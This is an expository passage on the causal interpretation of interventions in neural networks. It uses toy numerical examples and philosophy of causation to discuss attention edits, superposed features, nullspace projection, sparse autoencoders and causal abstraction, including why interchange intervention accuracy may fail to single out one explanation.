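Suppose an attention head reads three positions with values of 3, 6 and 9 (real values are vectors) and gives each a weight of one third, so its output is 6. A researcher wants to raise the first position's weight to two thirds. Adding about 1.39 to that position's score before the softmax gives weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the output falls to 4.5. But if the researcher overwrites the first weight after the softmax, the other two stay at one third, the weights sum to 4/3, and the output rises to 7.

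Changing an attention score and overwriting an attention weight are both proper interventions, and neither changes the equations for the other weights. But overwriting the weight produces a combination of weights that no prompt could produce, so changing the score is the better way to learn what the head does when it attends more to the first position.

Writing the constraint into the causal model as a₃ = 1 − a₁ − a₂ would also be a mistake. That equation is true in every natural run, but it wrongly predicts that overwriting a₁ will change a₃. The rival model Y = 7X likewise fit every observation but failed when someone set M.

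Normalization, which the earlier rule for a transformer layer left out, creates a similar problem. In many transformers, before an attention or MLP block reads the residual stream, the network divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives it a fixed length, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the network only divides the vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher overwrites the 3 with 0, the block reads (0, 1), so the second entry rises from 0.8 to 1 even though the researcher changed only the first. If the researcher overwrites the 3 with 30 instead, the block reads roughly (0.99, 0.13).

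Changing one number before normalization doesn't violate modularity in the causal model. Every normalized number has all the original numbers among its direct causes, and its equation stays the same. But suppose the first number encodes one property and the second another. A researcher who changes the first number, meaning to alter only what the next block receives about the first property, also alters what it receives about the second. Steering can easily do this, since adding a long enough vector shrinks everything else in the next block's input.

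### One matrix, many equations

It is harder to confine an edit to the weights. At position t, an MLP computes

mₜ = W₂ σ(W₁hₜ)

where hₜ is the vector it reads and σ is the nonlinear function. The matrices W₁ and W₂ have no t because the network uses the same ones at every position. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens they appear in 1,000 sets of equations, and they appear again in the equations for every other prompt.

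Overwriting the activations at one position is like catching one of Pearl's falling objects, while editing the matrix is like changing g. Suppose a toy network applies M = 2X at two positions, with inputs of 1 and 5, and adds the results to get 2 + 10 = 12. Setting the first M to 4 gives 14. Changing the 2 in the equation to a 4 also makes the first M equal 4, but the total is 24 because the second M also doubles. The carburettor is an even closer match, since sharing one matrix among all positions saves weights much as sharing one chamber saves metal.

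Some methods try to limit the damage. ROME makes what mathematicians call a rank-one change to a matrix:

new W = W + uvᵀ

The edit changes the matrix's output for an input vector h by u times the dot product v·h. The editor chooses v so that v·h is large for the vector that the model computes for a particular subject, such as Honus Wagner, and chooses u to produce the new answer. The output stays the same only for input vectors at right angles to v. If v·h is 1 for Wagner and 0.3 for another baseball player, the edit changes the output for the other player by 30% as much.

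We could add the matrix to the causal model as another exogenous variable, with arrows to every position. The edit would then be a valid intervention on the matrix, but it still wouldn't be an intervention solely on the network's recall of facts about Wagner.

### Making two edits in either order

If two edits change separate things, their order shouldn't matter. Geiger, Harding and Icard require this of interventions on different variables. *Causal Abstraction*, the earlier and more technical paper by Geiger and colleagues, adds that when two interventions target the same variable, the later one should override the earlier. They call a set of operations that meets both conditions an intervention algebra.

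Overwriting activations meets both requirements. Setting M to 6 and another activation to 2 has the same result in either order, and setting M to 6 and then to 8 leaves it at 8. The instruction "add 1 to the value M's equation gives" breaks the rule about repeated edits, because following it twice adds 2. The instruction "replace M's equation with M = 2X + 1" follows the rule, because repeating it changes nothing.

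The requirements can also hold for quantities that have no variable of their own. Geiger and colleagues give the example of edits that set one digit of a number. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 9 and the units digit to 1 gives 491 in either order. We can therefore treat the digits as separate variables, even though the model stores a single number.

Features and goals don't have variables of their own either, so it matters how a researcher sets them. Suppose two activations, A and B, are 2 and 3, and the researcher wants to control their sum and the difference A − B. If the researcher changes only A, setting the sum to 10 makes A equal 7, and then setting the difference to 0 makes A equal 3. In the opposite order, A ends up at 7. If the researcher instead changes both activations, so that setting the sum leaves the difference alone and vice versa, A and B both end up at 5 in either order.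 Both methods overwrite single activations, which is perfectly modular, but only the second gives separate control over the sum and the difference.

Passing this test doesn't show that the sum and the difference have any meaning in the network's computation, because Geiger and colleagues prove that any one-to-one redescription of a model's variables has a set of edits that meets the requirements. Features may not even provide such a redescription, since networks probably encode more features than they have dimensions.

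There is no such guarantee for goals, because many combinations of activations can amount to the same goal. A researcher could overwrite the output of every attention head that Sen Sharma and colleagues found, and each overwrite would be a modular change to the computation graph. But if some of those heads also carry information about the network's situation, the edit could change the network's goal and its beliefs together. According to *A Theory of Structural Determination*, a correct structural model is always modular. On that view, if nobody could change the goal without disturbing how the network forms its beliefs, a causal model with separate equations for goals and beliefs would be the wrong model of that network.

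## Superposed and distributed features as causal variables

LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease, HDL cholesterol protects against it, and a patient's total cholesterol is roughly the sum of the two. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use invented figures to show what can go wrong when someone treats the total as a cause. These are the chances of heart disease:

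| | LDL low | LDL high |
|---|---|---|
| HDL low | 40% | 80% |
| HDL high | 10% | 30% |

Total cholesterol is low when LDL and HDL are both low, medium when one of them is high, and high when both are. Suppose a treatment raises a patient's total from low to medium. The risk of heart disease rises from 40% to 80% if the treatment raises LDL, but falls to 10% if it raises HDL. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when, as in this case, setting the value of one variable leaves open the values of the underlying causes.

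Randomizing doesn't remove the ambiguity. A perfectly conducted trial of a drug that raises HDL would find a 10% risk of heart disease, but the results would not show that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol and a risk of 80%. Observational data don't resolve the ambiguity either. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 61% of those with a medium total have heart disease, which matches the risk under neither drug. According to Spirtes and Scheines, the most informative answer to what a medium total does is to give both 10% and 80%.

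Total cholesterol would have a definite effect on the disease if the risks were different. Suppose the risk is 10% when HDL and LDL are both low, 30% when only one is high, and 80% when both are high. Raising the total to medium then gives a risk of 30%, whichever kind the doctor raises. But the total might still have no definite effect on a different disease, such as one that depends on HDL alone.

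A researcher who sets a feature to zero in a neural network may be in the same position as the doctor, because many different sets of activations give the feature a value of zero.

### Ambiguous and fat-handed manipulations

When two studies of the same cause disagree, the problem may be the variable or the way researchers changed it. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, argues that these two problems need different remedies. Suppose two diets lower total cholesterol by the same amount, but one mostly lowers LDL and the other mostly lowers HDL. Total cholesterol is then a poor choice of variable, and researchers should replace it with LDL and HDL. Holding LDL fixed won't fix the problem, because an experiment that changes total cholesterol while LDL stays the same is an experiment on HDL.

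Now suppose the diets change LDL and HDL in the same proportions, but one of them also makes patients lose weight. That diet is fat-handed because it also affects the heart by a route other than cholesterol. Cholesterol may still have a definite effect, but to measure it the researchers need a diet that doesn't cause weight loss, or some way to estimate what the weight loss contributed.

An edit to a network can be fat-handed or ambiguous. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards politeness and measures how highly people rate its answers. If the steering vector also makes the answers longer, and people like long answers, the edit is fat-handed. If several vectors raise the model's politeness by the same amount but have different effects on the ratings, "make the model more polite" is ambiguous.

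### A variable that can't change by itself

Total cholesterol can't change unless LDL or HDL changes. Philosophers say that the total supervenes on the two components, and many think the mind supervenes on the brain. Baumgartner argues in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* that if it does, Woodward's 2003 definition leaves the mind with no effect on behaviour.

Suppose someone decides to raise an arm and does. The decision supervenes on a brain process, which causes the arm to move. Anything that changes the decision must also change the brain process, so it affects the movement through the brain process. That path bypasses the decision, because the brain process and the decision aren't cause and effect. This violates Woodward's third condition, that every path from the intervention to the outcome goes through the variable of interest. It also violates the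 fourth, because the manipulation always occurs with another cause of the movement. No intervention on the decision is possible, so the decision doesn't cause the movement.

If this argument works, it also works for features and goals, which can't change while every activation stays the same.

Leaving the brain process out of the causal model doesn't solve the problem, because Woodward's conditions cover all causes of the outcome, including those the model omits. Baumgartner considers restricting the conditions to variables in the model, but then too many manipulations would count as interventions. For example, if the model left out air pressure, always moving a barometer's needle to match the pressure would count as an intervention on the needle, and the needle would qualify as a cause of storms.

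Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, made a narrower change. In Baumgartner's reconstruction, the first two conditions stay as they were and the others become:

- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X, or through something on which X supervenes or in terms of which someone has defined X.
- I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that does not lie on one of those paths.

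Woodward also no longer asks experimenters to hold these underlying variables fixed when they test whether X is a direct cause. Experimenters don't test the effect of total cholesterol by trying to change it while holding LDL and HDL fixed, or test a drug by trying to vary it while holding its chemistry fixed. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he adds that the underlying variables are not confounders. An intervention on the higher-level variable changes them at the same time, in some way consistent with its new value.

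In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) reaches a similar result by a different argument. He thinks one variable can confound another only if we can manipulate them independently. Since nobody can change the decision and hold the brain process fixed, the two never belong in the same causal model, and the brain process can't disqualify an intervention on the decision. Some philosophers prefer to reject causation between levels. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain how levels are related without it.

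Baumgartner points out that the cholesterol analogy helps with the mind only if supervenience is relevantly similar to definition, and that this similarity has to be shown. The analogy seems safe for networks, because a feature or a goal, as a high-level variable, is by definition a function of activations. Woodward's revision therefore allows interventions on features. But it also allows interventions on total cholesterol, which can still be ambiguous, so interventions on features may be ambiguous too.

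### Three features in two dimensions

A feature spread over many units can still be easy to edit. Suppose a layer has two units and encodes "plural" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "past tense" along (0.8, −0.6). Switching off either unit damages both features. But the directions are at right angles, so a researcher can subtract the "plural" component of the activation vector and leave "past tense" unchanged.

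Superposition causes trouble because when a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so each feature interferes with some of the others. Millière and Buckner explain that networks can store many features efficiently this way when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

The smallest useful example has three features in a plane. Their directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ are vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

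w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, where each x is the strength of one feature in the input and each w is that feature's direction. To read a feature, later parts of the network take the dot product of h with its direction. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. So if features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1 and feature 3 is absent, the readouts for features 1 and 2 are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the readout for feature 3 is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

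A researcher now wants to remove feature 1. One way is to set its strength to zero, which means subtracting w₁ and leaving h = w₂. Another is to project out the direction w₁, which means subtracting just enough of it to make the readout zero:

new h = h − (w₁·h)w₁

Since w₁·h is 0.5, this subtracts only half of w₁.

| | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
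| Strength of feature 1 set to 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Direction w₁ projected out | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

"Setting feature 1 to zero" is a fair description of either edit, but the two edits affect feature 2 differently. Feature 2's readout was only 0.5 before the edits because feature 1 was interfering with it. Removing feature 1 ends all of the interference, whereas the projection ends half of it. The projected vector is w₂ + 0.5w₁, which is exactly what the layer would compute for an input with feature 2 at full strength and feature 1 at half strength.

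Many activation vectors give a readout of zero for feature 1, just as many combinations of LDL and HDL give a medium total cholesterol level. Setting both activations to zero is one way to get that readout, but it also erases feature 2.

Setting a feature's strength to zero requires knowing that strength, and the activations don't fully determine it. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 1 and 0 give the same vector as strengths of 2, 2 and 1. To remove feature 1, the researcher should subtract w₁ in the first case and 2w₁ in the second. If the researcher knows what was in the input, they can tell which to subtract. Otherwise they have to make an assumption, such as that as few features as possible are present.

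### When a threshold hides the difference

Networks usually apply a nonlinear function to readouts, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros and leaves positive ones unchanged. If only feature 1 is present, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which removes the interference. In this case the two ways of removing feature 1 also agree, since both leave a vector of zeros.

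When features 1 and 2 are both present, ReLU removes only some of the difference between the edits. Setting feature 1's strength to zero gives readouts of 0, 1 and 0, while the projection gives 0, 0.75 and 0. The readouts for feature 2 still differ because both are positive, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged.

Whether the difference between the two edits matters depends on how the next step uses feature 2. Suppose the next step outputs 1 for any readout above 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Its outputs are 1, 1 and 0 before the edit and 0, 1 and 0 after either edit, so "remove feature 1" has one definite effect. If the threshold is 0.8, the outputs start at 0, 0 and 0. Setting feature 1's strength to zero then changes the output for feature 2 to 1, while the projection changes none of the outputs.

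ReLU can also fail to remove interference when only one feature is present. If a layer packs five features into a plane, 72 degrees apart, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31. A single feature then produces a positive readout for both its neighbours, and ReLU leaves these readouts unchanged. The network would need a threshold above 0.31 to block them.

### What nullspace projection leaves intact

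Researchers have used iterative nullspace projection, which Millière and Buckner credit to Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), to test whether a model relies on a grammatical property such as number. They first train a linear probe to distinguish plural nouns from singular ones. Then they project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of directions that make no difference to its prediction. Since more than one direction may carry the information, they train a new probe on the projected activations and repeat the process. If the model does worse with the resulting activations, it was presumably using the property.

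A variant pushes activations across the probe's boundary instead of erasing the information. Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT to make a word look as if it were inside or outside a relative clause, and tested whether this changed the model's errors in matching verbs to their subjects.

Millière and Buckner compare nullspace projection to an intervention that leaves other causal mechanisms intact, by which they mean "the vectors' other meaningful dimensions". They are right that the mechanisms stay intact, since the projection only overwrites activations. The projection also preserves any feature whose direction is orthogonal to those the researchers project out.

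Features in superposition are different, as the chapter's account of interference suggests. Let c be the dot product of two feature directions of length 1. If only feature 2 is present, its readout is 1, and projecting out the direction of feature 1 reduces it to 1 − c². In the example with three features, c is −0.5, so the readout drops to 0.75 even though feature 1 was absent.

The problem is worse when features 2 and 3 are both present. Because the three directions sum to zero, w₂ + w₃ = −w₁, so projecting out w₁ leaves the zero vector. An edit meant to remove feature 1, which was already absent, therefore deletes both features that were present.

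Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and most pairs of features probably overlap far less than this. With a dot product of 0.1, one projection reduces a feature's readout by only 1%. But the losses add up over many rounds. If a feature has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 25 directions the researchers project out, its readout falls to 0.75 again. The method also removes whatever linearly correlates with the property. If most of the plural nouns in the training examples are also the subjects of their sentences, a probe for plurals may pick up information about subjects, and the projection will remove some of that too.

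Projection has one clear advantage over subtracting a feature at its estimated strength. In the toy example, the projected vector is the same whatever the strength of feature 1 was, so it retains no information about that strength. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, report that Canby and colleagues (2024) treat completeness (removing all the information about the target) and selectivity (disturbing nothing else) as competing aims for such methods. In a plane with three features, a projection can't be both complete and selective.

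When a model does worse after nullspace projection, it may have lost the property the researchers meant to remove, or something that overlaps with it. Projecting out the same number of random directions is a useful check for general damage, but it won't catch damage specific to features that overlap with the target.

### Can features vary separately?

Woodward requires the variables in a causal model to be independently fixable, meaning that each can be set to any of its values whatever values the others have. The three readouts in the toy example fail this test because they always add up to zero. A researcher can overwrite attention weights directly, but the program does not compute the readouts as separate values that could be overwritten. They are functions of two numbers, and no edit to those two numbers can set all three readouts at will. In general, a layer with d dimensions has at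 most d independently fixable readouts, however many features it encodes.

The strengths of the features work better as causal variables in one respect, since an input can contain any combination of them. But different combinations can produce the same activations in the layer. For example, an input with all three features at strength 1 gives the same activations as an input with none.

Researchers have tried to recover the strengths with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and rewrites each activation vector as

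h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

where the d's are dictionary directions and the f's are their strengths. Training keeps the error small and most of the f's at zero. To remove a feature, a researcher sets its f to zero. Even this leaves a choice, because the researcher can keep the error term or drop it. Dropping it also removes everything that the dictionary failed to capture.

The result also depends on the dictionary. Suppose the toy layer's dictionary has a fourth entry, equal to w₁ + w₂, because features 1 and 2 often occur together. The autoencoder can represent our vector with this one entry, which is sparser than using two. Entry 1 then has strength zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, while setting the new entry to zero removes both features.

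Something like this seems to happen in practice. Lin and Liu describe experiments in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one. Other experiments broke down features from the larger dictionary into combinations of features from the smaller one.

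Lin and Liu conclude that there may be no standard set of features, in which case it would be unjustified to credit any single feature with causing a behaviour. The missing third doesn't establish that by itself, since a small dictionary can leave features out and still be right about those it includes. The breakdown into combinations is stronger evidence, because it means that what counts as one feature can depend on how large a dictionary the researcher happened to train. (Whether whole high-level models are unique is a separate and harder question.)

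*MIB* tested more directly whether the features researchers find are good targets for interventions. Its tasks have known intermediate variables, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Researchers use a method to select features for a variable, patch those features from one run into another, and check whether the output changes as it should if only that variable had changed. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. Distributed alignment search, which trains its directions on the same kind of patching experiment, did best.

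That result shows that at least some variables have directions a researcher can patch with roughly the intended effect, but an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations may not find them. The tests covered four tasks and four main models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how separable the features of today's largest models are.

The choice of data can also stop researchers from separating two features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list entanglement among the known limits on editing one feature at a time, and give an example from the methods used to find features. Some autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If every pair differs in both sentiment and topic, perhaps because all the happy texts are about holidays and all the sad ones about illness, the method can't recover either concept separately,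 and editing the feature it finds will change both. The model may well represent sentiment and topic separately, and a few sad texts about holidays would help to show whether it does.

### When a coarse edit has a definite effect

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward gives a condition that rules out ambiguous manipulations. If a high-level variable X causes Y, then setting X to a given value must have the same effect on Y however the underlying variables produce that value. The temperature of a gas meets this condition for its effect on pressure. A vast number of molecular arrangements give the same temperature, and once the temperature is fixed, which arrangement the gas has makes practically no difference to the pressure. Total cholesterol, with the first set of figures, does not meet the condition for its effect on heart disease.

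Woodward accepts weaker versions of the condition, such as requiring the same effect for almost all of the arrangements, or only for the most likely ones. He also stresses that the condition applies to one effect at a time. For example, temperature and pressure aren't enough to explain a gas's specific heat, which requires quantum mechanics. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023), in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, regard it as a fact about our world, and a lucky one for science, that so many large-scale variables meet the condition. If a variable fails to meet it, the researcher has to look for a lower-level description that does better.

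Researchers can't assume that the same is true of trained networks, but they can check it for a particular edit. They could remove a feature in several ways, such as subtracting it at its estimated strength, projecting out its direction, using dictionaries of two different sizes, and patching in activations from a prompt that lacks the property. If the outcome they care about is the same each time, "remove the feature" has a definite effect on that outcome. In the toy example, the effect was definite with a threshold of 0.4 but not with one of 0.8. If the outcomes differ, researchers can follow Spirtes and Scheines and report the whole range. They may give less weight to edits that produce activations outside the network's natural range, but they should say so.

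Dong notes that coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases, and sees no need to abandon one whose effects vary only within reasonable limits. A concept whose boundaries are disputed is harder to deal with. Dong's example is race, which some people define by ancestry and others by social treatment, so "changing someone's race" can mean quite different changes. "Goal" may have the same problem. If one researcher counts a model's plan for reaching an outcome as part of its goal and another doesn't, they will make different edits but describe both as changing the model's goal.

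Woodward suspects that a high-level cause must meet a further condition, though he says he doesn't know how to state it precisely. A variable could have uniform effects and still be so scattered that nobody could measure or change it except piece by piece. Putting a gas in a heat bath, by contrast, changes its temperature by changing all its molecules in a coordinated way. The goal that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in 122 attention heads looks scattered, but a researcher can change all of it at once by changing the instruction in the prompt. This is similar to using a heat bath, but the new instruction also changes everything else the model computes from those words, so it may well be a fat-handed intervention on the goal.

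## Which high-level variables a network can be said to have

Woodward's definitions of causation apply only once someone has chosen the variables X and Y. An engineer who asks why a car crashed can start with familiar variables, such as the car's speed and the state of the road. A neural network has a variable for each activation but none labelled "goal", so a researcher has to show that the network has such a variable before asking what the model's goal causes.

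### Choosing the right level

Interventionism gives little help in deciding which high-level variables a network has. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, points out that Woodward requires only that a variable can take at least two values. Woodward also suggests a standard for good explanations called proportionality, which says that a cause should be just specific enough for its effect. In the usual example, a pigeon that pecks at anything red is shown a scarlet card and pecks. "The card was red" seems a better explanation than "the card was scarlet", because any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

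Franklin-Hall replies that this depends on what we compare scarlet with. If the variable's only values are scarlet and cyan, changing the card from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, so each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, which is all that proportionality requires. We could also require the variable to cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck. That rules out scarlet/cyan, but also red/not-red, because the pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. The best variable would then be "red card, food, tickling or stimulation" against "none of these", and no scientist would offer that as an explanation.

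Goals have the same problem. Suppose an agent in a grid moves north because its target lies that way. "Whatever makes the agent move north" also counts as a variable, and it covers the target's position, a mistaken belief about that position, and a steering vector that acts directly on the choice of move. Intervening on this variable always changes the agent's direction, but it can't show whether an edit changed the goal. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need more substantive constraints on variables.

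### Matching edits at two levels

Causal abstraction supplies one such constraint. A researcher proposes a simple causal model with the variables they want, along with a mapping from the network's activations to the values of those variables. The proposal passes only if interventions on the network and on the simple model have matching results.

An explanatory post from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, with three hidden units. The hypothesis is that it works in two steps:

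S₁ = x + y and w = z
S₂ = S₁ + w

For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, S₁ is 4 and the total is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, S₁ is 9 and the total is 15. If we carry S₁ over from the second run to the first, the simple model gives 9 + 5 = 14. We then test whether some part of the network behaves the same way.

To make the mapping visible, suppose that hidden unit L₃ holds twice the sum of x and y, that L₁ holds z, that L₂ does nothing, and that the output unit computes L₃/2 + L₁. The mapping is then S₁ = L₃/2 and w = L₁. There are two ways to get from the first run to the result of the edit:

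- Intervene, then map: overwrite the 8 in L₃ with the 18 from the other run. The network outputs 14, and its activations map to S₁ = 9, w = 5 and S₂ = 14.
- Map, then intervene: the unedited activations map to S₁ = 4 and w = 5. Set S₁ to 9 in the simple model, and S₂ becomes 14.

The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two routes always agree. Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

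τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network (the low-level model), H is the simple model, and "Run" means the values of all a model's variables when it runs. Lᵢ is the network after edit i. The function τ turns activations into high-level values, and ω turns an edit to the network into the corresponding edit to the simple model. In the simplest version, each high-level variable has its own group of neurons, the groups don't overlap, and some neurons (such as L₂) belong to no group. The equation must hold for every edit the mapping covers, which rules out ambiguous manipulations like the one with total cholesterol.

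### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks seldom meet the condition perfectly, and nobody can try every edit, so researchers report how often it holds. They choose a base input and a source input, patch the activations that supposedly encode a variable from the source run into the base run, and make the corresponding change in the simple model. Interchange intervention accuracy is

(pairs of inputs for which the two edited outputs match) / (pairs of inputs tested)

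Suppose we had wrongly hypothesized that L₁ encodes S₁. Patching L₁ from the second run into the first gives 4 + 6 = 10, but the simple model predicts 14, so this pair counts against the hypothesis. A wrong hypothesis can still make some correct predictions by chance. If the output is only yes or no, and each answer is right half the time, random guessing scores about 50%.

Interchange intervention accuracy can reveal differences that ordinary testing misses. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can answer every question correctly and still score imperfectly on this measure for a given simple model. Such a network solves the task in some way that the simple model doesn't describe.

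But a perfect score doesn't show that the simple model is the only one that fits. Consider another adder, whose hidden units just copy x, y and z and whose output unit adds all three at once. If we treat the first two units as S₁ and patch them from the second run into the first, the output is 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as before. We could equally hypothesize that the network adds y and z first. Patching the last two units gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as that algorithm predicts. Adding x and z first passes as well, so all three algorithms score 100% even though the network computes none of these pairwise sums separately.

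### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A mechanistic explanation of this network has to identify which logic gates it uses to compute XOR and which units compute those gates.

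They listed the network's circuits, meaning subnetworks that connect inputs to the output, ran each one alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every consistent way to read the units in these 85 circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could encode the intermediate steps. This search found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

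As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

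These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the 4 formulas out of 56 that passed. One combines "A or B" with "not both A and B". Another uses the negations of those two gates in the same neurons, which looks like a difference in labelling rather than in mechanism. But "A or B" got a perfect score when assigned to either of two neurons, which is a real disagreement about where the variable is.

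XOR is also an easy test to pass, because two bits allow only four inputs and sixteen pairs of base and source, each with a one-bit answer. A wrong hypothesis about a language model has many more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

### Redescribing a layer

Those searches assigned each variable to whole neurons. That would miss too much in most trained networks, because their features are spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a step they call translation before grouping the neurons. A translation expresses the activations in new coordinates without losing information, for example by rotating the space of a layer's activations. To patch a variable, the researcher rotates the activations, replaces some of the new coordinates with those from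 another run, and rotates back. Distributed alignment search, the method that did best in the *MIB* benchmark, learns the rotation from examples.

Whether a network appears to implement an algorithm can depend on how its neurons are translated into high-level variables. One example comes from a task that psychologists have used with children and chimpanzees. The network sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the relation within each pair, same or different, is the same for both pairs. The obvious algorithm determines the relation in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of neurons revealed this algorithm in a trained network, but a rotation of the network's activation space did.

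A translation can also attribute to a network a variable that the network doesn't compute. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with only two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair match and another for the final answer. Nothing in it computes whether the second pair match. But the final answer and the relation in the first pair together determine the relation in the second, so a translation can define a variable for it. To set this variable, the researcher overwrites the final answer with the value the obvious algorithm would then give. The circuit passes every test because the translation supplies the missing computation.

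### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough mapping

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this trick works almost everywhere. If there are no limits on the translation, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
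2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations would make the network produce it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice. The theorem covers patches whose values come from other runs, which is the kind researchers normally test.

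The proof turns the translation into a kind of lookup table. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, the translation can give each input a serial number and write it into every new coordinate. The coordinate for S₁ then "contains" S₁, because the serial number identifies the input and the input determines S₁. After a patch, the coordinate for S₁ holds one input's serial number and the other coordinates hold a different input's. No natural run produces that combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We choose activations that make the network output 14, which the third assumption guarantees exist, so the addition happens in the translation.

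A lookup table that exists in principle may be impossible to learn from examples, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. Their flexible mappings were neural networks that can be run backwards. On the same/different task, rotations and similar linear mappings did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which might suggest that the variables are only present early on. But flexible mappings were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. They reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

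One algorithm, which copied the first object into a variable and did everything else in a single step, scored only about 50% with every kind of mapping. A flexible mapping could reach 99% on 1,000 training examples but never got above 55% on 1.28 million, probably because the mapping network was too small to memorize so many cases.

They then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. For the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible mapping gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Accuracy was also perfect for untrained versions of all the smaller models, including two that still couldn't do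 the task after full training. Those models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

### Linear mappings only

The obvious remedy is to forbid such flexible mappings, and most researchers already use only linear ones. The Pythia experiment provides some evidence that this helps, since the accuracy of linear mappings roughly followed the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

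A better test uses a network whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues chose a logical task with two equivalent solutions, "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)". They trained one network to represent the intermediate steps of the first solution in its second layer, and another to represent those of the second. With linear mappings, the correct algorithm scored nearly 100% from that layer on in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With flexible mappings, both algorithms scored close to 100%, so the scores could no longer be used to identify the algorithm each network was trained to implement.

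That is good evidence for linear mappings, but the training had put each variable in its own set of neurons, where a linear method could easily find it. Ordinary training might not do this. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, but they cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the length of a vector encodes a symbol's position. A linear mapping could miss a goal encoded that way. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear mappings are more trustworthy, but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that even linear mappings can learn part of the task themselves.

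Nor does linearity make the answer unique. The adder that copies its inputs passed for three algorithms with no translation at all.

### Mappings that work on new inputs

A lookup table can't handle an input that isn't in it, so another useful check is to fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on quite different ones. Sutter and colleagues had used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names appeared in both sets. When they tested with different names, even flexible mappings failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a flexible mapping still scored 100% and a linear one did reasonably well.

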